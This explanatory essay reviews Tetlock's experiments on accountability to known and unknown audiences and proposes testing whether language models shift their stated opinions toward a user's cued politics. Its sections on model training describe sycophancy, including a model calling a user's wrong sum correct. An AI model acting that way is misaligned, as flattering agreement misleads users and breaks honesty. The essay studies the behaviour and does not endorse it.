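# Accountability to a known audience: how people and language models shift their stated views toward those who judge them

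## What is accountability, and why compare people with language models?

In social psychology, accountability is the expectation that one will have to explain and justify one's views or decisions to someone. Psychologists study it because it can change both the opinion a person states and how much thought they give it. The effect depends largely on who the audience is and whether the person has already formed an opinion.

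Suppose a university student is about to write down her opinion of the death penalty. The experimenter has told her that she will then have to defend it to another student while a tape recorder runs. In one version of the session, she learns that the other student is liberal on the major social issues and opposes capital punishment. In a second, the other student is conservative on those issues and supports it. In a third, she learns nothing about the other student. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, ran sessions like these with 325 people. The sessions covered the death penalty and three other policy questions. The study also included a group who did not have to defend their views to anyone. These participants marked their pages with a five-digit number they chose themselves, and the experimenter told them that the pages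 would go to researchers at another institution.

Someone who asks a chatbot about the death penalty can create similar situations. He can mention that he volunteers for a progressive campaign, mention that he votes conservative, or just ask. The chatbot runs on a language model, which its developers trained partly on people's ratings of its answers. Do its answers vary with the user's politics the way the student's opinions vary with her partner's?

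### Accountability and its neighbours

Expecting to have to justify oneself matters because doing it well or badly has consequences. *Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not*, an article on how people judge civilian casualties in war, lists penalties ranging from scornful stares to the loss of livelihood, liberty or life, and rewards as great as political office. Scholars of public administration tend to treat accountability as a relationship. *Issue prioritisation decisions by local politicians*, for instance, adopts a definition in which an actor is obliged to justify his or her conduct to a forum. Psychologists mostly study felt accountability, a person's own belief that others will evaluate her and may want reasons. This choice is partly practical, since an experimenter cannot easily give a student a constituency or a boss but can make her expect a conversation with a paragraph of instructions.

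The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who did much of this research, told the journalist Julie Beck in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* that accountability concerns "who must answer to whom for what under what ground rules". Its effect may change with any of these conditions. The person may or may not know the audience's opinions. The demand for reasons may come before or after she decides. The audience may judge how she reached the decision (process accountability) or how the decision turned out (outcome accountability). It also matters whether she thinks the audience has a right to ask, since people who sense an illegitimate attempt to influence them may assert their own views more strongly or stop engaging with the task. Researchers have tested many of these combinations on auditors, negotiators and job interviewers as well as students. Aleksovska et al. (2019) searched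 the literature up to 2016 and counted 266 experiments in 211 studies.

In practice, accountability comes with other pressures, such as being observed, and separating their effects takes care. The tape recorder alone could have made the students self-conscious. But as Tetlock and colleagues point out, every accountable group expected the recorder, whatever the partner's politics, so self-consciousness alone cannot explain any differences between those groups' answers.

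In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement* (2002), Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues tried to hold people accountable without identifying them. They had 150 students write a short essay on whether the United States should explore Saturn and then grade their own work. A third of the students expected to defend their grades under their own names to a graduate student who had won several writing awards. Another third expected to defend their grades to the same person anonymously, in writing. The rest did not expect to defend their grades. On an eleven-point scale, the named group gave itself 7.21 on average, the anonymous group 7.94 and the unaccountable group 8.27. The last two did not differ reliably, so on this task having to give reasons anonymously made very little difference.

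That result counts against defining accountability purely as having to give reasons, but the experiment has limitations. Of the 49 anonymous students who answered a check question, 21 said that they did not need to explain or defend their grades, compared with 5 of 45 in the named group. The anonymous condition may therefore have made too few students feel that they had to give reasons, although the difference in grades remained after a statistical adjustment for those answers. The students were also grading themselves for a stranger whose opinion of the essay they did not know, so the result doesn't show whether people have to be identifiable before they will move towards an opinion they do know.

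Having to justify a view also differs from having to communicate it. In experiments going back to Robert Zajonc in 1960, participants expected to pass their impressions on to a third party who knew nothing about the subject and so was easy to satisfy. The student in the death-penalty session faces someone who may know more than she does and can object. The two expectations can even have opposite effects. People commonly infer too much about a person's character from behaviour that the situation explains, and Tetlock and colleagues report that expecting to communicate an impression increases this error, while accountability reduces it.

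They also distinguish accountability from having a stake in the outcome. Making a judgment task more important has made people more overconfident, whereas accountability reduced overconfidence on the same kind of task. This distinction is less clear, because they acknowledge that stakes and accountability had similar effects in other experiments. Caring a great deal about capital punishment is different from having to defend a view of it, but either gives a student a reason to think harder.

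### Tetlock's three predictions

Early experiments on accountability seemed to contradict each other. Having to answer to someone apparently made people conformist in some experiments, thoughtful in others and stubborn in others. Negotiators who expected to justify a deal to constituents who favoured toughness found it harder to compromise. People who expected to justify their impression of someone paid more attention to all of the evidence and were more willing to revise their first impression. Decision-makers with little job security and a sceptical board put more resources into a failing policy.

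Tetlock tried to reconcile these findings in a 1985 chapter, with a theory he called the social contingency model. ("Model" here just means a theory and has nothing to do with language models.) Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of the chapter, describes its starting point as a picture of the decision-maker as a politician, which Tetlock offered alongside the usual laboratory picture of an isolated processor of information. The politician picture rests on two assumptions. One is that holding people answerable for their conduct is a problem in every society. The other is that people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those to whom they answer. Tetlock added a premise that was already common in psychology, namely that people are "cognitive misers" who prefer the solution that costs the least mental effort. Three conditional predictions follow:

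1. If a person knows the audience's opinion and has not yet taken a side, she will state a view closer to the audience's than she otherwise would. This is a strategic attitude shift.
2. If she does not know the audience's opinion and has not yet taken a side, she will anticipate objections and weigh several sides before settling on a position. Tetlock calls this preemptive self-criticism.
3. If she has already committed herself, she will spend most of her thought on justifying the position she took. This is defensive bolstering.

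The premise about effort connects the three. A student who knows that her partner is liberal has a ready-made answer that her partner will like, and adopting it spares her the work of weighing deterrence against the risk of executing an innocent person. Tetlock calls this shortcut the acceptability heuristic. If she doesn't know her partner's views, she can't use the shortcut. An objection could come from either direction, so she has some reason to look for the weak points in her view before her partner does. Once she has written down an opinion, changing it would make her look unwilling to stand by her convictions, so the only useful thinking left is finding arguments for what she wrote.

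The claim that people shift to save effort is the least secure part of this account. If shifting towards the audience were an automatic way to save work, it should not matter whether the student gets time to think beforehand. It would matter a lot under a rival explanation, in which she prepares for the conversation by imagining how her partner sees the issue, those arguments come to mind more readily, and they partly persuade her. In the 1989 experiment, participants shifted only when they had written out their thoughts before stating an opinion, which favours the rival explanation. Tetlock later told Beck that people sometimes move towards an audience without noticing and sometimes do so deliberately. The first prediction could still hold, since it concerns what people say to a known audience, whether they shift to save effort or because they have imagined the audience's view.

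Summarising earlier research, however, Sedikides and colleagues note that people shift their stated views when they know or can guess what the audience thinks, mostly on issues of little personal relevance to them, and mainly when the audience has some control over what happens to them. A convinced abolitionist whose partner has no power over her may well not change her stated view.

Tetlock and colleagues saw a complication in the second prediction. A student who faces a stranger can also take the lazy option of choosing the middle of the scale, where nobody will disagree with her very sharply. A moderate answer is therefore poor evidence of careful thought, so the researchers scored the reasoning separately from the opinion. Their score, integrative complexity, runs from 1 to 7 and measures how many perspectives a writer distinguishes and how far the writer connects them. Someone who supports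 the death penalty can score higher than someone who takes a moderate position.

In real situations, an audience's views can also be partly known. A person may have a reasonable guess about a stranger's politics, shift a little towards it and still prepare for objections. But even this rough contrast between known and unknown audiences has practical uses. Tetlock's chapter recommended further study of multiple advocacy, Alexander George's proposal for structured debate among advocates from different parts of an organisation. According to Psych Safety, a crucial part of multiple advocacy is keeping the top leadership's views unknown, so that nobody can simply argue for what the boss already wants.

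### How a language model comes by its answers

A language model begins as a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable values, often many billions of them. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run enormous quantities of text through the network. At each point it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the values to make the token that actually came next more probable. After enough repetitions, the network can plausibly continue almost any passage. The text comes from writers of every political persuasion, and the procedure favours likely continuations whether or not they are true.

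A network in this state will continue a question about the death penalty, but the continuation might be an answer, more questions or the rest of a forum post. To make it a usable assistant, developers train it further, and one standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model produces two or more answers to the same request, and a person marks which is better. People cannot read every answer that training requires, so developers use many of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers to a given request, with higher scores for the answers people preferred. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable.

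Raters are usually told to favor helpful and accurate answers. But a rater can only reward what looks good to her, which depends partly on her own opinions. Human ratings are also only one of several influences on a model. Developers use other language models as judges, and they train on mathematics and programming tasks where a computer can check the result.

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to match a user's views or wishes at the expense of accuracy or consistency. Adapting to a user is often harmless. A model can explain a court ruling more simply to a child than to a lawyer, as long as both explanations are correct. But a model that tells a user his wrong answer to a sum is right is being inaccurate. A question about the death penalty may have no correct answer, so the test is consistency, meaning whether the model states the same opinion to a liberal and a conservative who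 ask the same question.

A language model can shift its stated views toward a user's only if the conversation contains a user cue, which is anything that reveals the user's identity, politics or opinion. The cue may be explicit, such as "as a lifelong Republican" or "I think the answer is B", or it may be an indirect hint, such as the name of a church or a newspaper.

### The proposed comparison

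Approval shapes both the student and the language model, and both may have information about the views of the person whose approval matters. In Tetlock's theory, approval influences the student because she wants her partner to respect her. Training on human ratings can influence a model without the model wanting approval. It makes the kinds of answers that raters or the reward model scored highly more probable, which raises the question of whether agreeing with the user was one of the things that scored well.

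The approval also comes at a different time. The student anticipates a conversation that has not happened yet, while the ratings that shaped the model were given during training, mostly by people other than the present user. A model can therefore answer a question without being accountable in the psychologist's sense, because it need not expect to be asked for its reasons. Researchers can still compare behaviour by varying what the conversation reveals about the user and checking whether the model's answers change as people's answers do when their audience changes.

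Tetlock's first prediction applies fairly directly to language models. A model should state opinions closer to the user's when the user's views are visible than when they are not. A researcher can test this by asking the same question with a cue that the user is liberal, with a cue that the user is conservative, and with no cue, then measuring the distance between the answers.

For models, the second prediction is that answers should show more careful thought when the user's views are not visible, distinguishing more perspectives and connecting them better. This is harder to set up because the 1989 experiment had separate groups for "a stranger will question you" and "nobody will", and a bare question typed into a chatbot could correspond to either. Models can also take the lazy option of listing two sides and declining to choose, and such an answer would have to be scored for complexity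 by the same standard as a student's.

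## How do people respond when they must justify their views?

Tetlock compared known and unknown audiences in *Accountability and Complexity of Thought* (1983), two years before he set out the social contingency model. According to Psych Safety's summary, people who expected to justify themselves to someone with known liberal or conservative views shifted their stated positions towards that person's, but did not think in more complex ways. People who expected to face someone whose views they didn't know kept their positions but thought in more complex ways. This fits the first two of Tetlock's predictions. The 1989 experiment tested those two again, along with the third, which concerns people who have already taken a side.

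### How the 1989 experiment worked

Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned their 325 students to eight conditions, about forty students in each. The conditions combined four audiences (none, unknown, liberal, conservative) with two orders of work. Every student considered four policies:

- affirmative action quotas, which would guarantee members of certain minority groups a percentage of university places and jobs
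- tuition at the University of California, which at the time charged only fees for services such as student health care
- a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop making and deploying new nuclear weapons
- the death penalty for particularly brutal crimes

Students in the liberal-audience groups learned that their partner supported quotas and the freeze and opposed tuition and the death penalty. The conservative partner took the opposite side on all four. Because students were told these views directly, they had a very strong cue about what their partner thought.

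In the "thoughts first" conditions, students had five minutes to write down all their thoughts and feelings about the issues. They then rated each policy on three seven-point scales, from unfair to fair, foolish to wise and bad to good, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. In the "attitudes first" conditions, students rated the policies before writing anything. All the students knew from the start whether they would have to justify their views, and to whom. The researchers could therefore compare students who thought about the issues before taking a position with those who took a position first.

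The experimenter asked all students, including those in the accountable groups, for complete candour in their written thoughts and promised to keep these confidential. But accountable students learned that their partner would see their ratings and that the conversation would focus on those ratings, and they also signed their names. The promise of confidentiality makes it less likely that students wrote balanced lists of thoughts just to impress their partner, though they could still have used the lists to rehearse.

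### Scoring complexity

Three of the students' answers on the death penalty show how researchers score integrative complexity. One student called the practice barbaric, said that a civilised society does not kill to avenge a crime, however evil, and could not see why some people found this hard to understand. That answer scored 1. A second student was torn because some crimes seemed disgusting enough to deserve death, but courts make mistakes and might execute an innocent person. This answer scored 3 because the student recognised two considerations without connecting them. A third wrote that people disagree partly because some look at the question from the victim's point of view and others from the criminal's. This student thought circumstances sometimes justify leniency, and supported the death penalty only where guilt is certain and the crime especially vicious. This answer scored 5 because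 its conditions combine the competing considerations in one position.

A score of 7 requires a grasp of complicated trade-offs between values, and no student reached it. Even numbers mark transitions between the levels. Two trained scorers read the texts, and their scores correlated at 0.87. When they disagreed, the researchers used the score from the one who knew neither the hypotheses nor which condition a text came from.

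### What people said to an audience they knew

The table gives each group's average across the four issues. Higher liberalism scores mean more liberal opinions, and the scale's midpoint is 4.

| Audience | Liberalism, thoughts first | Complexity, thoughts first | Liberalism, attitudes first | Complexity, attitudes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 1.56 | 4.64 | 1.64 |
| Unknown | 4.68 | 2.05 | 4.50 | 1.39 |
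| Liberal | 5.49 | 1.66 | 4.71 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 1.76 | 4.67 | 1.47 |

When students wrote their thoughts first, their opinions moved towards their partner's. Compared with students who had no audience, those expecting a liberal partner were 0.69 points more liberal and those expecting a conservative partner were 0.43 points less liberal. Both differences were statistically reliable.

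The article's test statistics imply effect sizes (d, the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation) of roughly 0.76 and 0.60. These are large for social psychology, but they describe averages over four issues. Students' answers on different issues were only weakly correlated (0.18 on average), so their averages varied much less from person to person than their answers to any single question. On one typical issue, the same shifts would be about 0.5 and 0.4 standard deviations. Knowing the audience therefore had a moderate effect on any one opinion, and students who faced the same partner still disagreed a lot.

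Students with a conservative partner still averaged 4.37, on the liberal side of the midpoint, so the typical student was preparing to offer a conservative a milder version of a liberal view. The whole sample leaned left, and students listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones. Tetlock and colleagues think this liberal atmosphere made students less willing to move right. Lack of room on the scale can't explain the smaller shift to the right, since students who started at 4.80 had more room to move right than left.

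Earlier research had suggested that people shift their views mainly when the audience controls something they want. In this study, people shifted even though the audience was another student, who could offer little beyond a pleasant or unpleasant conversation.

### The shift that did not appear

Students who rated the policies first barely responded to their audience. The four group averages ranged from 4.50 to 4.71, and the differences were far from statistically significant. The group expecting a conservative was 0.03 points more liberal than the group expecting nobody.

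Tetlock's theory had not predicted this. These students knew who their partner was and had not yet taken a side when they started the rating scales, so the first prediction applied to them too. Tetlock and colleagues write in the abstract that the results supported all three predictions, but the first held in only one of the two orders.

In the discussion they are more cautious, and favour the rival explanation that students shifted because they had imagined their partner's view. The students' written thoughts fit this explanation. Students with no audience listed an average of 0.78 conservative thoughts per issue, compared with 0.49 for those expecting a liberal and 0.93 for those expecting a conservative. Students expecting a conservative also listed fewer liberal thoughts than those with no audience.

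The researchers also adjusted the opinion ratings for the number of liberal and conservative thoughts each student had listed. The shift shrank but remained significant, suggesting that these thoughts explained only part of it. After the adjustment, the difference between the two task orders was no longer reliable. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that the shifts came largely from thinking about the issues.

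This is reasonable evidence against a purely automatic shift, but it doesn't settle what the students were doing. A student might decide immediately to sound liberal and then list liberal thoughts in preparation, and the adjustment would give the same result. Students who wrote first also had both more time and a chance to organise their thoughts. A third group that waited five minutes without writing would have helped to separate these effects. Some of the shift remained after the adjustment, so the listed thoughts probably don't account for all of it.

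### What people thought when they did not know the audience

The result for unknown audiences was clearer. Among students who wrote first, those expecting a stranger averaged 2.05 for complexity, compared with 1.56 for those expecting nobody, which implies a d of about 0.87. They also scored reliably higher than students expecting a liberal or a conservative. The pattern was significant on three of the four issues and in the same direction on the fourth, tuition.

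Students facing a stranger showed little sign of moving to the middle of the scale. Their average opinion was 4.68, close to the 4.80 of students with no audience.

Still, 2.05 is a low score on a scale that goes up to 7, and it is below the level of the student who was torn between disgust at the crime and fear of executing the innocent. An increase of 0.49 would result if about one text in four moved from a score of 1 to 3. So more of the students who expected to justify their views to a stranger acknowledged that the other side had a point, but the typical student in that group did not write a careful analysis of the death penalty.

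A second measure showed a less clear contrast between known and unknown audiences. The researchers calculated the share of each student's thoughts that fell on the side, liberal or conservative, she had listed more often. A score of 1 means that all of her thoughts were on one side. The average was 0.82 both for students expecting nobody and for those expecting a liberal, 0.75 for those expecting a stranger, and 0.74 for those expecting a conservative. Expecting a conservative therefore led these mostly liberal students to list thoughts about as mixed as those of students expecting a stranger, although their texts scored lower for complexity.

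This makes sense if expecting disagreement also prompts people to consider the other side. A liberal student who knows she will meet a conservative can anticipate the objections. But the 1989 results pose a problem for this explanation. In Tetlock's earlier work, people who resisted shifting towards their audience thought in more complex ways than people who shifted. In 1989, that held for students facing a liberal, where those with more conservative opinions wrote more complex texts. Among students facing a conservative, the liberals who resisted shifting wrote texts no more complex than the others did. Tetlock and colleagues attribute the difference to the liberal campus. A liberal student there could expect most people to agree with her even if her partner didn't, so she may have felt less need to examine her view.

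### What changed once people had taken a side

Defensive bolstering should make people's thoughts simpler. Tetlock and colleagues expected simpler thoughts from everyone in the attitudes-first conditions, especially from those who were accountable.

The prediction about everyone failed, since marking an anonymous sheet did not make people think more simply. Students with no audience scored 1.64 when they wrote after rating and 1.56 when they wrote before, which is not a reliable difference. (One sentence in the article assigns these two numbers to the wrong groups, but its table and a later sentence support the order given here.)

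Complexity did fall among accountable students. Compared with students who had no audience, it was 0.25 points lower for those expecting a stranger, 0.32 lower for those expecting a liberal, and 0.17 lower for those expecting a conservative. The first two differences were clear. The article reports the third as F(1,78) = 2.70, p = .05, which is the p-value a one-tailed test would give. A conventional two-tailed test, which allows for a difference in either direction, gives about .10. The researchers had predicted the direction, so a one-tailed test is defensible, but this comparison alone is weak evidence.

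The order of the tasks made the most difference to students expecting a stranger. Those who wrote first scored 2.05, and those who rated first scored 1.39. That gap of 0.66 is larger than the difference between any two audiences when the task order was the same. Both groups faced the same demand for reasons and knew equally little about the person making it, but only those who rated first had put an opinion on paper before they started thinking.

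Students who rated first also listed more liberal thoughts than those who wrote first (2.16 per issue against 1.72), as one would expect if a mostly liberal group was defending its opinions. Their thoughts matched their ratings more closely too, with a correlation between liberal thoughts and liberal ratings of 0.74, compared with 0.60 for those who wrote first.

Students with no audience showed some of this as well. They listed 1.75 liberal thoughts per issue when they wrote first and 2.26 when they rated first. Committing privately to a rating did not reduce their complexity scores, but it may have shifted what they wrote. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that committing to a view leads people to simplify only when they also feel accountable. That conclusion fits the complexity scores better than it fits the number of liberal thoughts.

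Personality explained little. The researchers expected socially anxious students to shift most towards their audience, but they did not. Anxious students wrote more complex thoughts when they faced a stranger before taking a position, and simpler ones when they had already taken a position and faced a conservative. More dogmatic students wrote slightly less complex thoughts overall, but dogmatism did not predict whether students would examine their own views or defend them. These tests were exploratory and used groups of about forty people, so the few links that appeared are weak evidence.

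Accountable students said they were more nervous than the others (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale), but also that they were having more fun (3.93 against 3.15 on the same kind of scale).

### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No other research group appears to have published a direct replication of the full 1989 design, which varied both the audience and the order of the tasks. The 1983 and 1989 results support each other, but Tetlock was involved in both studies.

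The closest thing to an independent test, an undergraduate thesis, found no increase in complexity. In *The Effect of Accountability on Dialectical and Elaborative Complexity*, Ploger (2018) asked 185 students for their views on abortion, immigration, climate change and gun ownership. Ploger promised the unaccountable group complete anonymity and told the accountable group that they would have to explain their views to someone whose opinions they did not know. The two groups did not differ reliably in integrative complexity (p = .324). Accountability also did not change the balance between dialectical complexity, which comes from weighing opposing views, and elaborative complexity, which comes from developing several points in support of one view.

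With roughly ninety people per condition, Ploger would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the one in 1989. But more people dropped out of the accountable condition than the anonymous one (p = .007), so the groups he compared may have differed in more than accountability. If those who left had mixed feelings about abortion or guns, the remaining accountable students' thinking would look simpler than it should. If they left because they didn't want to think hard, the failure to find an effect is even stronger evidence against the theory.

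People can also respond to accountability by leaving, which Tetlock's three predictions don't cover. In *Coping with Accountability Cross-Pressures*, Green, Visser and Tetlock (2000) studied leaving, procrastinating and passing the buck as low-effort ways to avoid a decision. The students in the 1989 study sat with an experimenter and a few other participants, so walking out would have been awkward. Someone who can leave easily may prefer that to agreeing with the audience or thinking harder.

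Nobody has directly replicated the 1989 experiment. Zwaan, Nosek and Errington were among the researchers who attempted to replicate results from 164 quantitative papers in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 2009 and 2018, and about 49% of the papers replicated. That rate is only a rough guide to an experiment from 1989. I expect better odds for the shift towards a liberal audience and the extra complexity before a stranger, which had p-values below .001, than for the simpler thoughts before a conservative. Ploger's result lowers the odds for complexity before a stranger, but there is no comparable failure for the shift towards a known audience.

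### When people do not go along

Whether people conform also depends on their goals. In an experiment about a business decision, researchers primed some participants to focus on getting along with others and some to focus on being accurate. The participants then learned that another member of their group favoured a solution that was in fact poor. Only some of them expected to explain their own decision to that person.

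Participants who had an accuracy goal and also expected to explain themselves acted independently and made better decisions. Participants in the other three conditions conformed, including those who did not have to explain anything. Hearing a colleague's recommendation was apparently enough to draw them towards it, and an accuracy goal alone did not prevent this. Accountability to a known audience can therefore make people less conformist when their goal is to be accurate.

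This may be harder to achieve with political opinions. A business problem has better and worse solutions, so someone who wants to be accurate can aim for a good solution as well as her colleague's approval. Wanting to be accurate gives her much less guidance on the death penalty. Simply asking people to be honest is probably not enough either, since the 1989 students were asked for complete candour and still wrote thoughts that leaned towards their partner's politics.

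Outside the laboratory, people often answer to several audiences, and colleagues in the same meeting may care about different ones. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) studied this with professional staff from several advertising agencies. They privately judged 12 advertisements, received research data, and then predicted how much consumers would like each one. Brown varied how informative the data were and whether the staff expected to be accountable for their predictions.

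When they were accountable, research and account staff, whose supervisors tend to favour quantitative analysis, gave the data more weight, while creative staff, whose colleagues tend to value empathy and personal judgment, gave it less. Nobody had told either group which advertisements to like. Brown's interpretation is that they conformed to their own constituency's way of reaching a decision, which could make it harder for the departments to agree.

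Self-selection could also explain this result. People choose to work in creative departments partly because they already trust their own judgment, so when asked for reasons, they may have defended a method they believed in, whatever their colleagues thought. Brown could not randomly assign people to careers, so the difference between departments fits either explanation. Accountability also made the staff more confident in their predictions, whether or not those predictions were accurate.

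## When does having to justify a view improve thinking?

Accountability made Brown's advertising staff more confident, but it led the 1989 students who faced a stranger to write more complex thoughts. Its effect must therefore depend on what kind of accountability people face and what they have to think about.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the experiments to find out when accountability reduces errors of judgment, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse. They concluded that it encourages open-minded, self-critical thought only under fairly specific conditions. A person has to learn that she will be accountable before she forms an opinion, because people interpret evidence as they read it and can't easily go back and read it afresh. The audience also has to meet several conditions:

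- Its views are unknown. Otherwise she can simply adopt them.
- It cares about accuracy. An audience that mainly wants loyalty gives her a reason to offer loyalty.
- It cares about how she reached her judgment more than about how things turned out. She controls her reasoning, but luck may decide the outcome.
- It is reasonably well informed. She can bluff people who wouldn't recognise a bad argument.
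- It has a legitimate reason to ask. Otherwise she may dig in or stop trying.

The evidence for these conditions is uneven. It is best for the timing and fairly weak for the preference for process over outcome.

### Errors that accountability reduced

Tetlock tested the timing in three experiments. In the first, from 1983, 72 students acted as jurors in a murder case. Tetlock varied the order in which they read the evidence for and against the defendant, and they then judged how likely he was to be guilty. Students who didn't expect to justify their verdict were more inclined to convict if they read the incriminating evidence first, which is called a primacy effect.

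Tetlock and Boettger (1989) report in *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect* that accountability removed students' attachment to their first impressions and improved their memory of the evidence. The attachment disappeared only for students who knew before they started reading that they would have to justify their views. Those who found out afterwards were as attached to their first impressions as students who were not accountable at all.

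The second experiment, from 1985, examined the overattribution effect, the tendency to read too much character into behaviour that the situation explains. Tetlock had students read an essay about affirmative action and told them that the writer had either chosen his side or been assigned it. An assigned essay is weak evidence of what its writer believes, but students still tended to assume he held the opinion in it, unless they knew before reading that they would have to justify their impression of him.

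Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, studied overconfidence, such as being 90% sure of answers that are right only 70% of the time. They showed students how real people had answered 16 items on a personality questionnaire, then asked the students to predict those people's answers to other items and say how confident they were. Students who knew in advance that they would have to justify their impressions predicted more accurately and had a more realistic sense of how often they were right.

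This is the most convincing of the three results because Tetlock and Kim could check the predictions against real answers. Nobody could say whether the defendant in the murder case was guilty, so that experiment shows only that accountable jurors were more consistent and remembered more, not that they judged the case more accurately.

Tetlock and his collaborators ran all three experiments, but other psychologists were working on similar ideas. *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences* (Kruglanski and Freund, 1983) reports three experiments with 200 high-school students and 144 trainee teachers on first impressions, ethnic stereotypes and anchoring (staying too close to the number one starts from). In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter written for the American intelligence community, Tetlock and Mellers cite this work among the evidence that accountability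 makes people take facts against their hypothesis more seriously.

### Does marking yourself down count as thinking better?

Sedikides and colleagues found that accountable students gave their own essays lower grades. In the first of their four experiments, 77 students wrote about exploring Mars. The accountable students graded themselves 6.31 on average on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.82 for the others, a difference that was barely statistically significant. In the second, with 82 students and an eleven-point scale, the accountable students averaged 7.71 and the others 9.43. The third was the experiment on anonymity, about exploring Saturn.

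The test statistics imply an effect size (d) of about 0.45 in the first experiment and about 2.1 in the second. The second effect is very large for social psychology, and nothing obvious in the design explains why it is more than four times the first. If anything, it should have been smaller, because even the unaccountable students in the second experiment knew that a particular person would read their anonymous work.

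The second experiment also bears on whether the audience has to be well informed. Half the students expected their essay to go to a graduate student who had won writing awards, and the other half expected it to go to a high-school senior who was active in sports and several clubs. Students graded themselves lower for the graduate student (8.25 against 8.93), but accountability lowered the grades they gave themselves by a similar amount with either reader. People apparently become more modest even when their audience knows less than they do.

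In the fourth experiment, the researchers varied how judgmental the reader was said to be. One version of the reader had a reputation for judging "every single sentence", while the other would avoid forming any impression of the essay. Sedikides and colleagues concluded that identifiable students marked themselves down because expecting an evaluation made them focus on their weaknesses as writers.

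That resembles preemptive self-criticism, but it isn't clearly an improvement in judgment. In the first three experiments, the researchers compared students' grades only with other students' grades and had no independent measure of what the essays deserved. If most people overrate their own writing, lower grades are probably more accurate on average. But a student who thinks only about her weaknesses can underrate herself.

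### How irrelevant facts weaken a good prediction

Suppose you have to predict a student's grade average, and all you know is that he studies 31 hours a week. You would probably guess that it is high. If you then learn that he is cheerful and plays tennis three or four times a month, your prediction should stay the same, because neither fact is relevant to his grades. In practice, people move their prediction towards the average. Psychologists call this the dilution effect, because the irrelevant information weakens the influence of the useful information.

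Tetlock and Boettger suspected that accountability would make this worse. If accountable people try to use everything they know, they should do badly when most of it is useless. They gave 160 students a description of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some read only this. Others also read irrelevant facts, further reasons to expect the same result (for example, that Robert finds his courses very interesting), or reasons to expect the opposite. The accountable students expected to explain their impressions in a taped interview afterwards.

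The average grade at the university was about 3.0, and the experimenter told students to predict that figure if they felt they had no useful information. The table shows how far their predictions were from 3.0 on average, in either direction, and how complex their written impressions of Robert were on the usual 1 to 7 scale.

| What students knew about Robert | Distance from 3.0, not accountable | Distance from 3.0, accountable | Complexity, not accountable | Complexity, accountable |
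|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 1.40 | 1.35 |
| Hours plus irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.50 | 2.10 |
| Hours plus supporting reasons | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.45 | 2.05 |
| Hours plus opposing reasons | 0.18 | 0.08 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

On these averages, students who knew only that Robert studied 31 hours would predict a grade of about 3.6, whether or not they were accountable. After reading the irrelevant facts, unaccountable students would predict about 3.3 and accountable students about 3.1. The accountable students had disregarded more than four-fifths of the information in the study hours.

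Accountable students did not move their predictions towards 3.0 when they knew only the study hours, and when they had several good reasons to expect an extreme grade, their predictions were more extreme than those of unaccountable students. If they had simply been choosing predictions near the middle because those are easier to defend, they should have moved towards 3.0 in every condition.

The students' notes suggest that they went wrong by treating irrelevant facts about Robert as evidence of how well he did in school. One decided that Robert must be emotionally unstable, and so a poor student, because he had never dated anyone for longer than two months. Another took his cheerfulness as a sign that he was superficial. A third reasoned that someone who plays sports must have a lot of energy, which would help his grades.

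In the table, accountable students also barely distinguished irrelevant facts from real evidence against their prediction (0.11 and 0.08). In a second task, the same students rated how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser, on an eleven-point scale with 6 as the average. Irrelevant facts moved their ratings closer to 6. The distance fell from 2.35 to 1.45 points for unaccountable students and from 2.55 to 0.45 for accountable students.

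One could reasonably object to calling any of this an error, because people usually tell us things for a reason. A student might assume that the experimenter wouldn't have mentioned tennis unless it mattered. The researchers told students that the information might not be useful, and they chose facts that at least 80% of the people in an earlier test had called worthless for the prediction. Students could still have trusted the experimenter's choice of facts over their own sense of what was relevant. Tetlock and Boettger reply that dilution also appears in problems about drawing marbles from a bag, which have correct answers. That supports calling dilution an error in general, but Robert had no real grades to check these predictions against.

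### More complex and more accurate

In both Tetlock and Kim's study and Tetlock and Boettger's, students who had to justify their predictions thought in more complex ways. Their predictions improved in the first study but got worse in the second when the extra facts were useless. The results differed because of the information the students had. Each of sixteen questionnaire answers may be a clue to someone's personality, so a student can learn something by noticing that two of them conflict. When only one clue is useful and the other facts are irrelevant, it is better to rely on that clue than to try to take everything into account.

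In the dilution experiment, students who wrote more complex impressions made more moderate predictions when the facts were irrelevant (complexity and extremity correlated at -0.46 in both tasks). When the extra facts supported an extreme prediction, students who wrote more complex impressions tended to make slightly more extreme predictions, but that link was not statistically reliable. Complexity therefore seems to go with using more of the available information, whether or not it is relevant. However, it explains only part of accountability's effect. When the facts were irrelevant, accountability and the extremity of students' predictions of Robert's grades correlated at -0.36, and adjusting for complexity weakened the correlation to -0.21.

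Accountability can also change which mistakes people make without making them better at the task. Tetlock and Mellers imagine three analysts who are equally good at telling whether a country is building nuclear weapons. Because some countries that are building them look innocent and some innocent countries look suspicious, all three will sometimes be wrong. An analyst who expects blame for missing a weapons programme will be no better at telling the two apart, but she will accuse more countries, so she will miss fewer programmes and wrongly accuse more innocent countries.

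Other experiments found plainer harms. In a review of the research, Hall (2015) lists wasted resources, flawed performance evaluations and greater age stereotyping among the results of making people accountable. Tetlock and Mellers add that accountability can make people avoid risk and ambiguity indiscriminately, and accept reasoning that sounds plausible but is wrong.

People disagree to some extent even about which information is useful for forming a political opinion, so a higher complexity score can't show that a student is closer to the right answer on the death penalty.

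### Should people answer for their reasoning or for their results?

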